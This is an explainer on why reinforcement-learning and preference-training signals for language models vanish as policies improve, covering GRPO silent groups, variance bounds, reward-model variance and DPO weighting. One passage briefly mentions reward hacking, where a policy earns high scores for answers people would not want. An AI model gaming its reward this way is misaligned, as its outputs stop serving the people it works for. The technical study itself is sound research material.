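# Why training signal vanishes as a policy improves, and training methods built to survive it

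## What a training signal is and when it is said to vanish

A training signal is the information that a learning procedure uses to change a model. When a language model first learns to predict text, this information is plentiful because every next word in the training corpus serves as a correct answer. The later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver, mostly use comparisons between the model's own outputs. A person or a program scores or ranks the outputs, and the procedure shifts the model towards the better ones. The signal then consists of differences between outputs, so if none is rated better than the others, the procedure has nothing to shift the model towards.

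Those differences tend to shrink as the model improves. For example, a model might practise a fixed set of 1,000 maths problems, getting 30% of its attempts right at the start and 95% much later. By then it gets most of the problems right every time, so its attempts at those problems are all equally good. It still makes mistakes, but far fewer of the 1,000 problems have any effect on it. Researchers call this a vanishing or collapsing signal, and they use similar terms for some rather different difficulties.

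### From an output to an update

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a model by reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and it is treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, here a full worked solution. The reward is the number a scorer gives that rollout, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. If the policy solves a problem in half its attempts, a correct solution has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5.

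Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into changes to the model's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, builds his account on one proportionality. For a prompt x and a rollout y it reads:

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces y given x. The gradient term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The advantage, A, sets the sign and size of the move. The update makes the rollout more likely if A is positive, makes it less likely if A is negative, and leaves the parameters unchanged if A is zero.

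Using raw rewards instead of subtracting the average would not prevent the signal from vanishing. As Lambert explains, subtracting an average of this kind leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise. If every rollout earns a 1, training on the raw 1s moves the parameters in random directions, and these movements cancel over many samples.

The main training methods differ in where the judgment comes from. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, distinguishes between a learned judge and a program. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned judge. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any new answer a single score. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient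 algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. To keep the policy close to a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from just before this stage, the procedure subtracts a penalty as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same human choices but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh rollouts. It trains on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For each answer, DPO divides the probability under the policy by the probability under the reference policy. Lambert describes this ratio as an implicit reward, and training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The pairs often come from other models or older versions of the policy, whereas RLHF is usually on-policy, meaning it learns from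 samples of the current model.

A reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer, such as by testing whether a maths answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests. Developers often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) here, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek; *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) calls it a dominant approach to training on checkable answers. Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Instead of training that network, GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt, commonly eight or sixteen. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are).

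In a group of eight rollouts with four correct and four wrong, for example, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With seven correct, each correct rollout gets about +0.38 and the one failure gets about −2.65. With all eight correct, there is no spread to divide by, and implementations set every advantage to zero. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that as accuracy rose during GRPO training, most advantages clustered near zero, while a shrinking number of failures had increasingly large negative advantages.

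### Three ways to lose the contrast

In the simplest case, all the rollouts on a prompt get the same reward, even if their texts differ, and the group produces no reward-driven update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this a silent group. If the policy's success rate on a problem is p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, the chance that all eight are right plus the chance that all eight are wrong.

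Suppose first that all 1,000 problems are equally difficult. At a 30% success rate, one pass through the set gives about 58 silent groups and 942 that contain a comparison. At 95%, about 663 groups are silent and 337 contain a comparison. For a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty makes silent groups more common. A more realistic set might start with 600 problems at a 5% success rate, 300 at 60% and 100 at 90%, and finish with 900 at 99%, 60 at 90% and 40 at 12.5%. The averages are again 30% and 95%, but the number of problems that yield an update on a given pass falls from about 554 to about 130.

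Real problem sets do look lopsided in this way. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with public records of how often one fixed model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved each one. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give a silent group. Because the model was fixed, this figure doesn't show how the share changes as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that the number of prompts with every sampled answer correct kept rising during training.

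Equal scores occur at both ends of the difficulty scale and can hide large differences in quality. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, distinguish the period before a model first solves a problem from the period after. In the first period, a solution that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same 0 as nonsense, and in the second, a rambling correct solution gets the same 1 as a tidy one. When they trained a model with ordinary GRPO and rewarded only final answers, its correct solutions grew longer and kept much low-value reasoning, which the reward did not penalize.

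Training signal also weakens when a policy's outputs become alike. Suppose an improved policy solves a problem twice, using the same method and nearly the same wording. An annotator required to choose will still pick one, so the preference pair is recorded like any other. But DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and when the two texts are almost the same, these changes mostly cancel. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, deliberately avoided close pairs. They took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, reasoning that the difference within a pair matters more than which models wrote it.

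Something similar happens in reinforcement learning. Early in their experiments, the *DAPO* team saw the policy's probabilities concentrate on a few outputs, until the sampled responses in some groups were nearly identical. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) states that when candidates are homogeneous, the advantages vanish and learning stagnates. Nearly identical outputs therefore usually receive equal scores, but different outputs can too, as when eight quite different proofs are all correct.

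In the remaining case, the outputs differ and one of them is better, but the overseer cannot tell which. Suppose the 1,000 problems have no answer key and someone has to mark long proofs by eye. A weak policy makes obvious errors, but as it improves, the remaining errors become subtle, and the marker may do little better than guess. The updates may not shrink, because every comparison still has a winner and a loser and so still moves the parameters. Updates based on random guesses cancel out only over many comparisons, and if the marker consistently favours longer proofs, the policy moves steadily towards writing them. Because the size of the updates doesn't reveal the problem, this loss of signal is harder to notice than a batch full of groups that produce no update.

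The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Harder problems can restore the contrast when scores are equal, but they make things worse when the overseer is already guessing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that training on self-generated data works where answers can be checked, as in code and maths, and degrades where they can't.

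### The vanishing gradients of deep networks

The vanishing gradient problem is an older problem in machine learning with a similar name. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each parameter affects a network's error, works backwards from the output and multiplies by a factor at every layer. In a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, it multiplies by a factor at every step. If the factors are smaller than one in size, their product shrinks fast. For example, twenty factors of one half multiply to less than a millionth. The parameters nearest the input then barely change, even when the error at the output is large. Engineers address this through network design, for example by adding connections that skip layers.

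Network depth does not cause silent groups. A silent group's advantages are zero before backpropagation begins, so its gradient is zero however well the network is designed. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own single-parameter policy, so there were no layers for a gradient to fade across. The share of silent groups still rose towards one as the policies mastered their problems.

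### Self-play, amplification and why alignment depends on them

The same loss of contrast appears in self-play, which Chen and colleagues define as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. In one form, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. If the solver gets every task right, its attempts all receive the same score again. In another form, the policy's answers compete with those of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training. Once the two sets of answers are indistinguishable, there is no reason to prefer either.

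Amplification gives a model extra help or computation, and distillation then trains it to match the helped performance unaided, so the signal is the gap between the helped and unaided performance. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert describes a related, smaller-scale method that the software company Cursor used to train its coding model Composer 2.5. A judge reviews the model's work for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model with the hint then acts as teacher to the same model without it. Each word or word fragment counts as good to the extent that the hint made it more probable, so a hint that changes no probabilities provides no signal.

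Whether such signals last is particularly important for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Lambert recounts that human data was the only source of reliable feedback in the early days of RLHF, but that this changed as models improved. He estimates that one human preference judgment costs between one and ten dollars or more, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. Developers at the frontier also have no stronger model to learn from. Several proposals for supervising systems more capable than their overseers work within this limit by having the model help produce the answers, criticism or comparisons that train its next version. Each round requires a difference between better and worse outputs and an overseer able to recognise it. Each successful round reduces the difference available to the next, unless something restores it.

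## Why rewards that do not vary give no update

A group of rollouts that all get the same reward gives no update. More generally, if rewards on a prompt barely vary across the rollouts the policy could produce, the expected update on that prompt is small, however many rollouts the trainer samples and however bad the policy still is.

### The variance bound

For a prompt x, let V be the policy's expected reward and r(y) the reward for a rollout y. Reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the gradient of V, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Let s(y) stand for ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes y more likely. Statisticians call s the score function, though it has nothing to do with marks. The gradient is then an average, written E, over rollouts sampled from the policy:

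∇V = E[r(y) × s(y)]

The probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, so raising some means lowering others, and the average of s(y) is exactly zero. This is why subtracting the average reward does not alter the expected update:

∇V = E[(r(y) − V) × s(y)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. Here this gives:

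‖∇V‖ ≤ σ × √E[‖s(y)‖²]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and the other factor measures how strongly the parameters influence the output probabilities. As long as that factor is bounded, the gradient must go to zero when σ does. *GoLongRL* (2026), a report on training models to handle long inputs, uses this inequality to justify rescaling rewards separately for each type of task.

V does not appear on the right-hand side, so a policy that always earns 0.2 out of 1 on a prompt gets no update from it, just like a policy that always earns 1.

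The bound works in one direction only, because rewards can vary without producing a useful gradient. If a marker gives right-or-wrong marks by tossing a coin, the marks have the largest possible variance, but the expected gradient is zero because they do not depend on the text. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images as well as text, proves as a partial converse that a small enough gradient step on a prompt raises the expected reward by at least an amount proportional to the reward variance. However, the proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the variance, which excludes the coin-tossing marker.

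### The 2023 theorem and its experiments

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind for language models and tested whether it mattered in practice. Their Theorem 1 holds for any parameters θ and any input x, with rewards between −1 and 1:

‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ(x; θ) × σ^(2/3)

L is the length of the output in tokens (words or word fragments), and σ is the standard deviation of the reward for x under the model. The factor γ is the most that a small parameter change can move the logits (the raw numbers that the network converts into next-token probabilities) at any position and after any partial output.

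The proof splits outputs into two groups by how far their reward is from V. By Chebyshev's inequality, outputs whose reward is more than c away have a total probability of at most σ²/c², and they contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient. The rest contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c = σ^(2/3) makes the total at most 6Lγσ^(2/3).

The exponent of 2/3 comes from splitting the outputs this way. The same proof shows that s(y) is at most 2Lγ, and substituting this into the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives a tighter bound of 2Lγσ. At σ = 0.001, for example, the theorem limits the gradient to 0.06Lγ, while the tighter bound limits it to 0.002Lγ. Both bounds go to zero with σ, and the experiments don't depend on which one is used.

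PPO, the usual algorithm at the time, maximizes a clipped substitute for the expected reward. The substitute compares the policy with a copy saved at the start of each iteration. Razin and colleagues show that its gradient obeys nearly the same bound:

‖∇V_PPO(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ(x; θ) × (σ^(2/3) + (2/δ) × TV)

Here δ is PPO's clipping parameter, and TV is the total variation distance between the policy and the saved copy, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. This distance is zero at the start of every iteration and usually stays small, so clipping does not strengthen the weak training signal from a prompt with little reward variance.

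Adam, the standard optimizer for training language models, enlarges small gradients but does not change how much each prompt contributes relative to the others. It rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients, but only after the contributions of all the prompts in a batch have been combined. A prompt that contributes a thousandth as much as another still does so after rescaling. Raising the learning rate has the same limitation.

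The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, both tiny by present standards, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. The team estimated the mean and standard deviation of the reward for each input by drawing ten outputs per input, using samples of 5,000 training inputs. They then trained the models with PPO and Adam and compared the results with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on reference answers.

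Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose rewards were low and barely varied. The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their outputs scored about equally badly. In NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of an input's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning mostly changed rewards on inputs that already had some variation, while supervised fine-tuning changed rewards on both kinds of input.

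The usual adjustments did not help. With default settings, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.101 on NarrativeQA. Nine alternatives, with higher learning rates, more random sampling or a bonus for varied outputs, reached between 0.011 and 0.080. Adding a supervised phase before the reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, led to 96% of the final reward that the full phase gave.

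These results might also have arisen because the models sampled good outputs too rarely to estimate the gradients, even if the true gradients were large enough. To test this, the team built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could score all of them and compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels per example. They then gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1, and for some examples the rewarded label was not one of the original labels. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training learned them quickly.

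For a simplified linear model, they also proved that the time reinforcement learning needs to correct a misclassified example grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while the time supervised training needs grows no faster than log(1/σ). Ignoring constants, these are 10,000 and about 5 at σ = 0.01. The controlled tasks are strong evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence of how common the problem is in current models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

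### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward's variance depends only on the success rate p. The reward equals its own square, so both average p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that if the output has T tokens and no token's score function is larger than B, the gradient is at most 2BT√(p(1 − p)).

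GRPO works from a sampled group and never observes p. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the group's standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick prove that, for the first update on freshly sampled rollouts and leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the GRPO step on one prompt is exactly:

step = √(k(G − k))/G × (average s of the correct rollouts − average s of the wrong ones)

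The step scales with the standard deviation of the rewards even though GRPO divides by it. Before the division, the correct rollouts together carry a weight of k(G − k)/G², which is the square of the standard deviation, and the wrong ones carry the same weight with a minus sign. Dividing once by the standard deviation leaves weights equal in size to the standard deviation. When one of eight rollouts fails, its advantage is large, at −2.65, but the multiplier for the whole step is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

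Two well-known variants treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, so its step scales with the square of the standard deviation. DAPO still divides by it but discards groups where it is zero and replaces them with groups from other prompts, which makes DAPO partly a method for choosing tasks.

| Method | Multiplier with 4 of 8 correct | With 7 of 8 correct | With 8 of 8 correct |
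|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| DAPO | 0.50 | 0.33 | group replaced |

Omitting the division changes what the training maximizes. On average, Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate p. With large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, which weights a small improvement more than twice as heavily at a success rate of 5% or 95% as at 50%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99 in 150 steps, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. DAPO was the fastest but had to oversample by a factor of 3.5.

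The next table shows how quickly the signal shrinks for groups of eight. The last column is the average GRPO multiplier over random groups, with a group counted as zero if its rewards are all equal.

| Success rate p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Chance of a silent group | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99% | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 66% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.46 |
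| 0.8 | 0.16 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 92% | 0.03 |

### How a prompt can create the signal

The success rate depends on the wording of the task as well as the policy, so a new prompt can change it before any training. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested this on grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset, using OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text.

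When the prompt described the answer format but gave no examples, the model got 0.08% of the answers right. Although 62.6% of its responses had the required format, many contained only the repeated question or scraps of web markup. Adding three worked examples to the same prompt raised its accuracy to 18.3%.

At a success rate of 0.08%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a correct answer. Hou calculates that a run of 200 steps would sample 6,400 groups, of which about 40 would have any signal. At a success rate of 18.3%, 80% of groups would have a signal by the same formula.

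Both percentages assume that every question is equally hard. In the first batches of two runs with the worked examples, 23 of 32 groups (72%) and 14 of 32 (44%) had mixed results. A spread in difficulty would lower the share in this way, and single batches are noisy. Still, the prompt raised the signal from almost none to a usable amount. Over 200 steps, accuracy rose from 21% to 47% in one run and from 23% to 50% in the other.

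Hou also trained the model in two runs of 80 steps, with a prompt containing only the question and a request to mark the final answer. The initial success rate was 0.23%, or about 0.6 correct responses in a batch of 256. One run reached an accuracy of 8.9% and the other 1.3%. Very rare successes can therefore be enough to start learning, but the outcome depends heavily on which rollouts happen to succeed.

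The same study gives reason for caution about the simulated gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. In the simulation each problem had its own policy, whereas a language model shares its parameters across problems, so progress on easier problems can carry over to harder ones.

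### The two ends of the scale

Success rates of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same reward variance and the same chance that all rewards in a group are equal, in which case the group gives no update. But the policy at 0.01 can still gain up to 0.99 in expected reward, compared with 0.01 for the policy at 0.99.

A small gradient is partly appropriate when a policy is near the maximum reward, because there is little left to gain. But the remaining failures can matter more than their share of the reward suggests. A policy that gets each step of a hundred-step job right 99% of the time completes only 37% of such jobs without error. At 99.9% per step, it would complete 90%.

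When the success rate p is near zero, the small gradient does not indicate how much the policy could improve. At p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 rollouts on average, or 125 groups of eight. The group that contains it has a multiplier of 0.33, the same as a group with a single failure. The tiny average in the table therefore combines a long series of zeros with an occasional large step, whose direction depends on one lucky rollout. This would explain why Hou's two runs with the bare question ended so far apart.

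In the linear model of Razin and colleagues, rewards are 1 and −1, so a policy with initial success rate p has a reward variance of 4p(1 − p). When p is small, halving it doubles their lower limit on training time. Supervised training does not depend on the policy finding a correct answer, because the training data supply one.

### What larger groups buy and what they cost

The rollouts in a larger group are less likely to all receive the same reward, which would give no update. On the Big-Math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 59% of groups would give no update with four rollouts, 32% with sixteen and 17% with sixty-four. They assume that the 11.2% of problems that the model solved in none or all of its 64 recorded attempts would give no update at any group size. This makes their estimates somewhat too high, since a problem with a success rate of 1% would go unsolved in 64 attempts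 about half the time.

Larger groups are less often silent, but the expected update does not grow in proportion. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a method like Dr. GRPO, the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, where G is the group size. Groups of eight therefore already give 87.5% of the true gradient on average, silent groups included. A larger group mainly improves the estimate of the average reward, which makes the update steadier. GRPO gains more from larger groups when the success rate is near 0% or 100%, because it divides by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 50%, 11 rollouts give 95% of the update that a very large group would give, whereas at 5% or 95% it takes 69.

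The cost is either more computation or fewer prompts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out the trade-off for a fixed number of rollouts per update, and Gong and colleagues later refined it. With B prompts and G rollouts on each, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is:

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

The constant c₁ reflects how much the gradient differs between prompts, and c₃ reflects the noise from judging each rollout against only a few others. If the total number of rollouts, BG, is fixed, a larger G means fewer prompts, which raises the c₁ term and lowers the c₃ term. The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁). With the constants that Gong and colleagues measured partway through training, this is about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for a set of competition maths problems. The analysis leaves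 out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The case for sampling rollouts in groups is weaker if the average reward can come from another source. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates it from the model's internal activations. With such an estimate and a fixed number of rollouts, one rollout on each of many prompts gives the least noisy gradient. In the paper's measurements, gradients were consistently noisier with eight rollouts per prompt. Using one rollout per prompt avoids groups with identical rewards, but the variance bound still applies. At a success rate of 0.99, a correct rollout would have an advantage of 0.01 and a rare failure one of −0.99, and the average update would be as small as before.

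Group size seems to matter only modestly unless groups are very small. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with group sizes from 4 to 128 and 1,024 rollouts per update. Groups of 32 did best at nearly every stage, but most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs. Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Its average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 40.8% with groups of 4, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. The dip at 32 suggests that much of this variation is noise. Re-estimating the best size during training gave 45.1%.

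*Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions using searches, used groups of five. Reducing the group size to three lowered its score by 0.9 points, partly because so many groups gave no update. Increasing it to eight raised the score by 0.1 points but took 46% more computation. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) trains robot-control models with a method that extracts some signal from groups with identical outcomes. With 512 rollouts per update, its advantage over ordinary training was largest for groups of eight and almost disappeared at 32, where few groups had identical outcomes.

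Enlarging the group is an inefficient remedy for the hardest problems. At a success rate of 0.001, a group needs 693 rollouts for an even chance of containing at least one success. The same number of rollouts would fill 86 groups of eight on problems that the policy solves half the time, and nearly all of those groups would produce an update.

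## How preference training loses its contrast

Exact ties are common when a verifier marks answers right or wrong. A reward model scores answers on a continuous scale, so eight answers almost never tie, but the variance bound still applies. If the scores on a prompt all lie between 0.701 and 0.703, the expected update is tiny, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

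Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that accuracy alone does not determine how fast a policy improves. They measure improvement by a ground truth reward, a hypothetical exact score for what people want. Their Theorem 1 concerns t, the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount γ:

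t ≥ C × v^(−1/3)

Here v is the variance of the reward model's scores under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on γ, on the output length, on the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and on how strongly the parameters influence the logits. The bound applies to gains in both the ground truth reward and the reward model's score. Cutting v by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

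The 2023 theorem bounded the gradient only at a given moment, so a small gradient might still have grown quickly. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher-order derivatives shrink along with the gradient.

Theorem 2 compares two reward models. It assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output, and exact gradients. Let y* be an output whose true reward beats the starting average by more than γ, and let π₀(y*) be its starting probability. For any starting policy and any number T, however large, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with

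t ≥ c × T

where c does not depend on T. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/N, where N is the number of possible outputs, for which t is at most of order 1/π₀(y*), provided the penalty is small.

The proof constructs both an accurate and an inaccurate reward model. The accurate one ranks every output correctly but gives them all scores between 0 and 1/T. The inaccurate one gives one good output, y*, a score of 1 and all the others scores near 0, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy still moves towards y* quickly because y* scores far above the rest.

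This does not make inaccuracy an advantage. At almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others. An inaccurate reward model also makes reward hacking more likely, in which the policy earns high scores for answers that people would not want. If a developer skips training and instead samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters.

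In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied all the scores by a constant to widen the differences between them, but the trends did not change. They warn that this also multiplies the noise in the sampled gradient. GRPO already rescales the scores on each prompt by dividing by the group's standard deviation. This recovers the original advantages if a reward model has only shrunk its scores in proportion, but it amplifies error if the small differences are mostly error.

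*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to discrete rewards to raise their variance, and reports faster convergence and better performance. But noise that does not depend on the text adds nothing to the expected policy gradient, so any gain must come from something else, such as random movement that helps the policy explore.

### What the experiments measured

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs from the policy and from the dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate one with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

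| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

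Training on the squeezed ground truth raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model worked better than the ground truth itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

Across the five trained reward models and the squeezed ground truth, initial variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and accuracy on dataset outputs had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance predicted the gain less well for Pythia-1B, where the correlation was 0.41. It was 0.26 for a version of that model with different initial fine-tuning, for which the reward models had similar variances.

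The squeezed reward is also an artificial case. The training algorithm, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation. Shrinking the scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts therefore almost removes those prompts from training. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often real reward models compress their scores this much.

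### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which outputs the policy produces, so the same reward model can distinguish between one policy's outputs but not another's. Theorem 3 shows this with two reward models and two good outputs, A and B. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for B. Suppose a policy produces A with probability at least c and B with probability at most 1/T². Under the first reward model, the time to improve by γ has an upper limit that does not depend on T. Under the second, it grows at least in proportion to T, because nearly every output gets the same score of −1. If the probabilities of A and B are reversed, so are the results, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

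To check this, the team trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B its largest gain in true reward, 0.320. For the instruction-tuned version, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain, 0.124, compared with 0.097 from RM-Tulu-V2-8B. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance throughout and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was the least accurate and did not give the largest true gain for any of these policies.

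The practical effect looks modest. Several differences between the leading reward models were no larger than the variation between runs, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B ranked first for all three policies with about three billion parameters. But the theorem also applies to one policy at two points in its training, so a reward model that separates the early answers well may give nearly equal scores to the later ones.

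*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes how training itself can produce such a plateau. Suppose one output earns a reward of 1, a mediocre output earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. Each output's contribution to the update is proportional to its probability, so if the mediocre output starts out much more probable than the best one, it gains probability faster. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, the reward variance falls close to zero, and progress stalls.

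If the reward for the mediocre output is wrongly set to −1 instead, the policy moves straight towards the best output. The time this error saves grows without limit as the best output's starting probability, q, shrinks. Training provably takes at least order q^(−14/13) time with the correct reward and at most order q^(−1) with the wrong one. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed speedup is only about 2.9 times when q is one in a million.

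Ranking accuracy weights all ranking errors equally, so it misses such effects. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors.

### The two factors in the DPO update

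The DPO update can vanish too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

(In this formula and below, σ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation.) RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the reference policy. The best policy for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the difference, leaving the margin:

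m = β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

DPO minimizes −log σ(m). The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and the gradient of m is β times the difference between the two score functions. The update is therefore:

step ∝ β × (1 − σ(m)) × (s(w) − s(l))

In the DPO gradient, the factor 1 − σ(m) weights the direction s(w) − s(l). As Lambert points out, DPO computes this gradient exactly from the stored pair, so a stall in training cannot be due to unlucky sampling.

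At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however good or bad the answers are. As training increases a pair's margin, its weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at 5. With the common setting β = 0.1, a margin of 5 needs a total shift of 50 in the log-probabilities, which is only 0.1 per token for answers of 500 tokens. In the experiments that introduced DPO, removing the weighting could make the model degenerate.

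The difference between the two answers' score functions, which sets the direction of the update, shrinks as the answers become more alike. If both score functions have length 1, their difference has length 1.41 when they are at right angles, but only 0.14 when their cosine similarity is 0.99. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the rejected answer returns that number or zero, whichever is larger. The two answers give different results only when every number in the list is negative, so the pair provides little contrast.

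The two factors also interact. In a simplified model with a single pair, very small steps and a fixed direction of length D, the margin after training time t satisfies:

m + e^m − 1 = β² × D² × t

The margin reaches 1 when β²D²t is 2.7, and reaches 5 when β²D²t is 152. If D is ten times smaller, reaching any given margin takes a hundred times as long.

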